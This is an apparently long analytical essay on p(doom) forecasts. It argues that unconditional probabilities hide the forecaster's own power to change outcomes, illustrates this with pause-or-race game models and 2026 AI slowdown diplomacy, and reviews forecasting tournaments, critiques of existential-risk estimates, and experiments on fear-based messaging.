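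In 2026 a critic on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, argued that stating p(doom) as an unconditional number obscures the speaker's own power to change that probability. This was one of the critic's main objections to p(doom).

### Discovering an answer and deciding it

The critic asks how likely a person is to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An observer can only estimate this, but the person can settle it by choosing. The critic calls someone who is right by discovering how the world is a wizard, and someone who is right by deciding how it will be a king. Asking for p(doom) invites everyone to answer as a wizard, including people who run companies and countries.

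One commenter saw no conflict between predicting an action and choosing it. The commenter, alone at a keyboard with no reason to speak, put the chance of saying "Zimbabwe" near zero and pointed out that this estimate already allowed for the choice. The critic agreed that a forecast does no harm once someone has chosen. The danger is that people forecast first and never notice they had a choice. Marušić had the same worry about a runner who predicts whether she will race, but in existential-risk work other people are also listening to the prediction.

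In the critic's next example, a husband tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of their divorcing within five years. She may take this as a sign that he doubts the marriage, and answer 14%. He then raises his own figure, and so on until they divorce. At each step, both respond sensibly to real evidence about how committed the other is.

Whether the estimates in such an exchange level off or keep climbing depends on how strongly each partner reacts to the other's. Suppose each partner's estimate is ten percentage points plus half of the other's last estimate. Starting from 8%, the estimates rise to 14%, 17% and 18.5%, and settle at 20%. If each partner instead adds six points to the other's last estimate, the estimates also start at 8% and 14%, but they continue to 20%, 26% and 32% and stop only at 100%. The couple can't tell from the first two numbers which case they are in. The critic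 suggests that they talk about what in particular might end the marriage, or ask "Do you also want to be married?" and accept a yes, which is a pledge in Salamon's sense and not a bet.

Cheerful forecasts can also defeat themselves. The critic had met people whose p(doom) was low because they were sure that humanity would see the danger and slow down. The developer known as 15, who expects humanity always to find ways to intervene, reasons similarly. Take someone who puts the risk at 90% if companies race and 2% if they slow down, and who is 97% sure that they will slow down. Her p(doom) is

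0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 2% = 4.6%.

A minister who hears only the 4.6% may conclude that nobody needs to slow down. If enough ministers conclude this, the risk becomes 90%. The forecaster believes that slowing down is essential, and the minister would have learned this from her two conditional forecasts.

Published forecasts also distort later ones. In another of the critic's examples, people guess how many beans are in a jar. The first person writes 1,000. A famous expert thinks the answer is 5,000 but sees the first guess and modestly writes 3,000. This may well make the expert more accurate, but anyone who averages the two written guesses gets 2,000 instead of 3,000, because the first guess counts twice. Hinton's public range, like the expert's 3,000, allows for other people's opinions.

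### Pausing and racing

The critic applied the divorce example to leaders who say that they don't expect their rivals to slow down, which is also a reason AI companies give for proceeding. Listeners may infer that a speaker who expects no cooperation doesn't intend to cooperate either. A simple game shows when that inference does damage. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs to one of them are:

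| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 2 |

Let p be her credence that the other will pause. Pausing is then worth 10p, and racing is worth

8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p.

Pausing is better when 10p is greater than 2 + 6p, or when p is above 50%. At 60%, pausing is worth 6 and racing is worth 5.6, while at 40%, pausing is worth 4 and racing is worth 4.4.

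Each developer will pause if it thinks the other will probably pause, and race if it thinks the other will probably race. If both make the same forecast, it comes true, but developers who both expect a race end up with 2 each instead of 10. So a leader who correctly predicted that her rivals would race has not shown that she was right to race, because her prediction may have been one of their reasons for racing.

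An optimistic forecast can confirm itself only if the people who hear it have some reason to believe it, such as an inspection or a first step that requires a sacrifice. A developer who intends to race still has good reason to promise a pause, because she gets 8 if the other pauses and only 2 if the other races. Her rival knows this, so sounding hopeful isn't enough to bring about a pause.

### When racing pays more

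Now raise the reward for racing alone from 8 to 12. Racing is worth

12p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 10p,

which is 2 more than pausing at every value of p. Even a developer who is certain that the other will pause does better by racing. Both therefore race and get 2, and no amount of confidence in each other helps.

Changing the payoffs does help. If a government penalizes a developer by 3 for racing, regardless of what the other developer does, racing is worth 10p − 1 and pausing is best at every credence. A government can impose this penalty on companies within its borders, but no higher authority can impose it on two rival governments.

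Which of these games is closer to the real one depends partly on a conditional forecast, the chance of disaster if one developer races alone. Suppose that racing alone brings 12 if it goes well and nothing if the winner loses control of its AI and everyone dies, and the other payoffs stay the same. If the chance of disaster is one in three, racing alone is worth 12 × 2/3 = 8, as in the first game. If it is one in two, racing alone is worth 6, and a developer should pause if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will pause. If the chance of disaster is below one in six, she should race whatever she expects the other to do.

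Grim forecasts can make a pause more or less likely. Rivals will find it easier to pause if they believe that racing will probably kill them, and harder if they believe the others will race anyway. A p(doom) of 80% may rest on both forecasts, and someone who hears only the 80% can't tell which to act on.

### Promises in the autumn of 2026

AI companies and governments were in something like this game throughout the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described every company and country as facing intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Many employees may have wanted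 the option of slowing down, but rivals can act on that wish only if each knows that the others share it and know that it is shared.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The second depends on other companies and the third on other countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead or chair three rival developers, all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would let evaluators in, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

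The endorsements required almost no sacrifice, and in the game a developer who meant to race would have made them too. David Sacks, a former Trump official, drew that conclusion and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. The evaluators are better evidence, because rivals could eventually learn from them whether a company had kept its word. By December Amodei had written a second essay, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a legal speed limit among Amodei's proposals. Such a law would change the payoffs, so it could work even if the companies didn't trust each other.

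China is the harder case. Amodei thinks that if US companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. If that makes pausing alone worth −6 instead of 0 in the first game, a developer should pause only if she is more than 80% confident that the other will. He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little advantage. If he is right, a mild slowdown requires much less trust. For example, if slowing alone is worth 1, the required confidence falls to one in three.

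Nine days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in September, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both had rejected a slowdown in AI and that in China the American calls for one looked like an attempt to keep the lead. A country that is behind has good reason to distrust such an offer. Yet the two governments soon agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little detail in China's record of the meeting. The same post describes an article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal that warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown.

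The forecast of no slowdown agreement has held so far. But a diplomat who had decided against proposing talks because of it would have missed the talks that took place.

### Warnings meant to prove false

Some people publish a grim forecast because they hope it will turn out wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), proposed that people deciding about a powerful technology without knowing what it will do should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. He reasoned that the bad outcome may be irreversible, whether or not it is more likely. A person can follow this rule without expecting disaster, just as Pettit's client plans for a $110,000 bill without expecting one.

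Ordinary expected-value reasoning often leads to the same choice as Jonas's rule. If a delay does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 100, the delay is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Jonas's rule leads to a different choice only when the bad prognosis is extremely unlikely, and in those cases it can be exploited as in Pascal's mugging, since anyone can describe a worse disaster. The rule also gives no clear answer when there are two bad prognoses. Amodei fears losing control of AI if companies go too fast and handing it to authoritarian powers if democracies go too slowly, and both might be irreversible.

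The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks the main obstacle is disbelief. He argues that people knew about global warming for decades without really believing what they knew. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* introduces his remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", through a parable by Günther Anders. Noah has grown tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in mourning and goes into the city. A crowd asks who has died. He says that they have, and when they ask when, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark so that the forecast "may become false."

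Dupuy contrasts this with ordinary prevention. A radio station reports heavy traffic on a road so that drivers will take another route. The report describes what would happen if they didn't, and nobody thinks the station was wrong if the road then clears. Dupuy doubts that people take a catastrophe seriously while they see it as one of many possible futures. He wants them to imagine themselves after the event and look back on it as both accidental and inevitable, the way an audience sees Oedipus killing his father.

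He admits that people who are fully persuaded that a disaster is fixed may lose sight of the purpose, which was to prevent it. The parable suggests that they don't need to be so fully persuaded. The carpenter offers his help because he thinks the prophecy can still become false, and he would have no reason to offer it if he were certain he would drown. The carpenter has understood Noah's performance as a conditional forecast, delivered with unusual force. Whether that kind of force moves real people is a question for experiments.

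If a warning gives a probability, it can stay true and still do good. Suppose that the risk of extinction would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in the published figure frightens people into reducing the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes x will be right if

x = 60 − x/2,

which gives x = 40. Publishing 40% is accurate and has cut the risk by 20 points. In the divorce example each forecast raised the next, whereas here a higher forecast lowers the risk.

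Publishing a forecast of 80% would cut the risk to 20%. A forecaster who cares more about survival than accuracy therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and once listeners realise this, they will discount whatever she publishes. The 40% forecast, unlike the 80% one, passes Salamon's test for honest leadership, because it would have the same effect on people who knew how the forecaster had arrived at it.

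Successful warnings also earn little gratitude. Dupuy quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists whose disasters never came: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." But every forecaster whose prediction failed can say the same. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares today's AI forecasts to Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. One way to tell a warning that worked from a mistaken one is to check whether people did what the forecaster thought was needed to avoid disaster. The world's population has more than doubled since Ehrlich's book without food running out, so his forecast was mistaken. If governments agreed to halt AI and nothing terrible happened, it would be much harder to tell whether the warning had worked, because nobody would have seen what happened without the halt.

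### How much can one person change?

The main objection in the comments on the LessWrong post was that almost nobody has the influence over the outcome that p(doom) supposedly obscures. One commenter had thought that the difference between his best and worst conduct would change the chance of doom by less than 0.01 of a percentage point. Another used to refuse to give a number, saying that it depended on their own actions. People would ask whether this commenter really believed that one person could shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent, which the commenter admitted was a pretty good reply.

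Most people, such as a nurse or a programmer, can state an unconditional p(doom) without concealing any significant power over the outcome, but a president can't. The critic partly conceded this, writing that some people do lack power and that it can be useful to quietly ask oneself whether cooperation is likely.

The reply from the other side is that people who reason alike decide together. One commenter compared it to voting: "we" can change a great deal, and "we" consists of people who each say "me". The second game shows what this would mean. There, racing was best at every credence because a developer's own choice gave her no information about the other's. If instead the two think so similarly that they will make the same choice with probability q, pausing is worth 10q, and racing is worth

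2q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 10q.

Pausing is now better whenever q is above 60%. Two developers who reasoned almost identically would both pause and get 10 each, while strangers playing the same game would get 2.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this calculation is legitimate. Causal decision theorists count only what a choice causes. Her pausing doesn't make the other developer pause, so she would gain 2 by racing whatever he did. Their opponents reply that she can't expect to be the only one to think of this, and should choose as if she were choosing for everyone who reasons as she does.

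Even if the opponents are right, the argument matters only if enough people reason alike. One commenter thought that such links between decision-makers were very rare. Another replied that they should be common, because ways of thinking descend from common ancestors and spread through conversation. The first suspected, however, that the link weakens very quickly as two ways of thinking diverge. If 10,000 researchers could each reduce the risk by 0.0005 of a percentage point, someone whose reasoning they all share is in effect deciding on a reduction of five percentage points. If only 100 share it, she is deciding on a reduction of 0.05 points.

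She has a reason to act even without settling this, because by Gowers's arithmetic her own 0.0005 of a percentage point amounts to about 40,000 expected lives. The AI executives who endorsed Amodei's essay didn't need to reason exactly as he did either, since they could read it.

### The case for asking anyway

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview show where he asks guests for their p(doom). His own is 50%, and he explains how it informs his choices in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. He accepted much of the critic's argument, agreeing that people who all put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90% would waste their time arguing over whether 30% or 70% was better. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some dispute giving a probability at all, and others say something like 0.1%. He finds that their views on policy often follow from this. He thinks asking for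 p(doom) may yield only one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, but that it is the best place to start.

Another commenter defended asking for a probability because politeness can hide how worried researchers are. Some AI safety researchers are cheerful and never mention that they expect AI to kill them. If someone asks them how large the risk is, they say "high", which a climate scientist would also say about climate change. Asking for a probability usually reveals what they think, even if they first say they dislike the question.

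The critic would rather ask people what has changed their minds than ask for their p(doom). In the post's example, Gloomer is pessimistic by temperament and starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising alignment technique, which he counts as 11-to-1 evidence for survival, so his odds fall to 99 to 11, or 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, which sounds like despair when he reports only the number. When asked what he has learned, he describes the technique, and a more cheerful person can use that information without adopting his temperament.

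The two sides want much the same conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* values the number mainly because it lets the questioner ask "why?", and grants that publicising such numbers may make people reluctant to hold a view that those around them don't share. Asking a stranger for their p(doom) does little harm and quickly reveals large disagreements. But a minister talking to another government would do better to give, instead of p(doom), the risk if both governments race, the risk if both slow down, and the conditions on which her own will slow down.

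## How reliable estimates of existential risk are

A minister who asks for the existential risk under each policy will get estimates that nobody can check directly, because humanity has never gone extinct. She can still find out whether well-informed people give similar estimates and how accurate their past forecasts have been.

### The tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, who had outdone nearly everyone else at predicting political events up to about two years ahead. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates that both groups accepted. They paid participants for persuading others as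 well as for good forecasts.

Experts and superforecasters did not converge in their estimates of existential risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

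This result is weaker evidence that argument is useless than it seems, because the debate was often poor. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic question. Feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten the reasoning. The participant had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

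The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intensive follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other.

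Part of the disagreement seems to have little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. There could be a good reason for this, since AI might help somebody make a pathogen, but the pattern also seems to reflect a general difference in how fragile people think the world is.

Estimates differ even on which danger is worst. One reader of the results noticed that superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. Toby Ord's estimates put the risk from an engineered pandemic at 33 times that from nuclear war. His figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that can hardly explain a 250-fold difference between the two ratios. A donor choosing between the two causes would reach opposite conclusions depending on which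 estimates they used.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

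### How the forecasters did on nearer questions

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Their worst forecast concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

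Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, because both groups also expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so it gives little reason to trust the experts' 6% over the superforecasters' estimate.

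The newest results show the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026.

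Forecasters are adjusting their predictions about AI, but not always fast enough. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact, superforecasters by about twice as much. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

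Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, while others have predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were right or close on four of the benchmarks it examined and far too low on only one, a test of hacking skill. Progress was slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the measurable part of AI progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%.

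Superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI, but that doesn't prove they underestimated the danger. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well about what it would do in the near term but disagreed about what would follow. Forecasters do think speed matters, though. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in May and June how likely AI is to cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

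These conditional forecasts are the ones planners need most, and they are harder to make and check than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on standard questions but did much worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. He also points out that a correct conditional forecast need not reflect cause and effect. If the opposition tends to win elections when the economy is bad, a forecaster can correctly predict a bad economy given an opposition victory, even though the victory would not cause it. The same could happen with an AI treaty. Governments might sign one only after a frightening accident, in a world that was already unusually dangerous. The risk given a treaty could then be higher than the risk without one, even if the treaty made everybody safer.

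In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts from four leading AI models, which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The models' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, compared with 5% from the expert panel. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models are skilled at short-run questions, but, as with people, this is little evidence of how accurate their long-run estimates are.

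### The case against using the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument for ignoring all these figures in public policy. They think a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction by AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but none helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded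 thousands of small impacts and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle AI.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to how widely forecasts varied in the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

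A good track record normally helps to decide whose judgement to trust, but it can't do so for estimates of existential risk. In one thought experiment, a forecaster knows the exact probability of every event. A second forecaster knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred event. The two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by very little each time. Under the usual scoring rules, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who exaggerates remote dangers ten-thousandfold can therefore have an excellent record.

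They add that scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for calling a real danger impossible than for overstating a remote one, so an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. This part of the argument is weaker. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Her best report under such a rule is the average, 2.8%, which is far above the middle of her range. But 2.8% is also the right number to use for a decision, because it is the overall chance of disaster given her uncertainty.

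Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection. Governments owe citizens an explanation when they restrict what people may do, and a forecaster's hunch is a poor one. This objection applies to a law against releasing powerful models but much less to a person choosing a career, and both accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

Critics reply that a government which declines to estimate still has to decide. In June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Waiting for a reliable probability would have meant leaving access open. If a restriction is justified only when the risk is above 2%, an official who rejects it as unjustified is acting as though the risk were no higher than that, whether or not she writes down a number. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the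 forecasting platform Metaculus defended writing down probabilities because they let others keep track of who has been right about AI progress. She saw them as an addition to scenarios and verbal arguments, not as a replacement.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the original essay raised a more direct objection, asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

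Neither side has given up its main claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again rejected estimates of existential risk as a basis for policy and recommended making society more resilient instead. The institute still collects these estimates, though it now asks far more often how they depend on AI progress. Its results support the two critics on one point, since forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has not shown whose long-run estimates are more reliable. But the results also weaken the advice in the 2024 essay, which was that anyone who insisted on using the numbers should prefer superforecasters to AI experts. Superforecasters have since made less accurate forecasts about AI than the experts have.

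### Worry that a person can see coming

Even an estimate that nobody can check against the world has to be consistent with the same person's other beliefs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this in 2023 to criticise his own. Two years earlier he had put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that once such systems existed, he would put the risk at about

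5% / 65% = 7.7%.

When he imagined actually facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than a 5% estimate implied. He concluded that his estimate had been too low and soon more than doubled it.

The rule behind this is that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. She can still expect her credence to rise. In Carlsmith's example, a passenger is on a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead that would kill her one time in ten, so her risk of death is 8%. She will probably learn that there is a waterfall, which would raise the risk to 10%, but there is a 20% chance she will learn that there is none, which would lower it to zero. The weighted average of the two is still 8%.

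The rule does limit how large a rise she can expect. Suppose her credence is p and there is a chance q that it will later be x times as high. Since no credence can fall below zero, the average of her future credences is at least q × x × p. That average has to equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction by AI at 0.38% should therefore put the chance that she will ever agree with the experts' 3% at no more than about one in eight. If she thinks an impressive new model is probably coming and would probably persuade her, she should raise her estimate now.

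A forecaster's current estimate of risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their probability, so the record on AI progress matters to that estimate. Alexander observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. A forecaster who expects this to continue, and who thinks rapid progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress, already has a reason to move towards the higher figure she would give for rapid progress. The same rule applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99% sure of doom should see at most one chance in ten of ever falling to 90%, and few people who have followed AI for a decade could honestly put the chance of that much good news so low.

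### Who makes the estimates

The strongest reason to suspect that published estimates are too high is that people who think a risk is small rarely spend their careers studying it. Suppose a thousand people read the same case for AI catastrophe, and 550 then put the risk at 1%, 300 at 5%, 100 at 20% and 50 at 60%. If half of the last group join the field, along with a tenth of those at 20%, a fiftieth of those at 5% and none of those at 1%, the field has 41 members and a median estimate of 60%. The median among all thousand readers is 1%, and this gap arises without anyone in the field reasoning badly or changing their mind.

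Publication filters arguments in a similar way. A researcher who thinks of a new way for AI to escape control has something to publish, while one who spends a month on the question and finds nothing alarming usually doesn't. Newcomers therefore read many detailed accounts of how disaster could happen and few of why nothing happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add, much as King did, that stating a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause.

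The tournament offers some evidence of this. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a wider group of AI experts for a later panel. When it compared them with its AI models in 2026, the panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10%, half of what the tournament's experts had given in 2022. AI had advanced much faster than expected in between, so the different choice of experts probably explains a good deal of the drop. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, which left little time to consider catastrophic risk alongside the other questions.

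Selection can also lower estimates. Superforecasters earn their status on questions about the next two years, where predicting little change is usually right, and that habit could make them slow to take an unprecedented event seriously. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that about a million forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. People whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to find the risk acceptable, and those who find it unacceptable may resign. Correcting for selection in only one direction will therefore just reproduce the view a person started with. Selection also doesn't show that the majority who estimated 1% in the invented example were right, since the people who joined may have understood the argument better.

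### A certainty that did not come true

In December 1960 the novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that they faced a choice between a risk and a certainty. The risk was an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, which the other side might break. Without one, he said, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

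Most of the conditions that Snow said would make disaster certain were met. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the American and Soviet arsenals together nearly doubled during the decade. Snow's forecast was conditional, and his defenders can point out that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did agree in 1963 to stop testing above ground. But that treaty left them free to keep building weapons, and they did. Between Snow's forecast and the end of 1970, nobody used a nuclear weapon in war, and none exploded by accident.

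So he was wrong to call it a certainty. It is harder to say whether he was wrong to be so frightened, because surviving a decade doesn't show that the risk was low. Suppose that in 1960 someone thought the chance of a nuclear explosion in the coming decade was equally likely to be 5% or 99%. A peaceful decade would have cut her credence in the 99% figure from 50% to about 1%. If she had instead been split evenly between 5% and 50%, the same decade would have cut her credence in the higher figure only to 34%.

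A high estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s looks more reasonable in light of what happened during the decade than it does if we consider only that the world survived. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962 at between one in three and even. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off, scattering plutonium over the countryside but causing no nuclear explosion.

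A longer record is more informative. If the chance of a nuclear explosion in war or by accident had been 50% in every decade since 1960, the world would have had about one chance in a hundred of getting this far without one. At 10% a decade, it would have had about an even chance. Extinction is different because survivors will always find that humanity has survived, however great the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. There is no such record for superintelligence, because nobody has lived alongside it for even a decade.

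### Planning with a wide range

A person who thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are equally likely to be right should estimate the risk of extinction by AI at 1.7%, more than four times the lower figure. She would have no reason to treat the risk as zero while the two groups disagree. If she doubted both groups, her range would widen in both directions.

With a range that wide, she can ask how each plan would do at different points in it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Outside testing of AI models cuts the risk by a tenth and, because it also catches ordinary faults, brings benefits worth half a unit more than it costs. A long halt to development cuts the risk by half and costs 30. Preparing for a halt, for example by working out how to verify one, costs 1 unit and gives governments an even chance of learning the true risk in time and halting if it is high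 enough. All these numbers are invented. The net value of each plan is then:

| Plan | Risk 0.1% | Risk 1% | Risk 10% | Risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 50.5 |
| Preparing for a halt | −1 | −1 | 9 | 109 |
| Halting now | −29.5 | −25 | 20 | 220 |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Only testing meets that standard here. It is a sensible minimum, but a government that did nothing else would give up about 170 units if the risk turned out to be 50%. Requiring every policy to be worthwhile at the low end of the range amounts to planning for the low end. The commenter who said that uncertainty cuts both ways wanted policies to be good at the high end too.

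Halting now fails badly if the risk is low, so its supporters need to argue that the risk is high, and an unstable estimate is a weak basis for that argument. The case for both testing and preparing requires a much weaker claim about the risk. Doing both would lose less than half a unit at a risk of 0.1%, and would gain far more than testing alone at 10% or 50%. Someone who doubts every published p(doom) can support both, and so can someone like Samin, who would go further.

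## Experiments and surveys on hope, fear and action

An accurate forecast can do harm if the people who hear it stop working. Pettit thought this was common, whereas van der Lugt thought pessimists persist longer than optimists. Psychologists have tested several claims like these, mostly on members of the public who had just read something about climate change.

### Gloomy and cheerful news

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report the largest of these experiments in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises meant to encourage climate action, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" account of what climate change would do.

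Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. They could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They earned one tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

The gloomy account increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, but people who read it seem to have planted fewer trees than the control group. Three other exercises also seem to have reduced tree planting. One made climate change feel closer to home, another appealed to people to work together, and a third had people write a letter for a child to read in the future. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider it possible that gloom makes people talk about a problem while feeling helpless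 to solve it, but that would not easily explain the result for the appeal to work together, which was hardly gloomy. All four exercises were among the longest, so people may have lost patience before the tree-planting task. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time, which suggests that impatience was not the only cause.

None of the eleven exercises led people to plant more trees than the control group, where 53% had already finished all eight pages of the tree-planting task. The gloomy account also seems to have lowered support for climate policy among people who had doubted that climate change was a serious problem. A campaigner who chooses a grim message to get supporters to spread the word might therefore find that it works badly on a sceptical minister.

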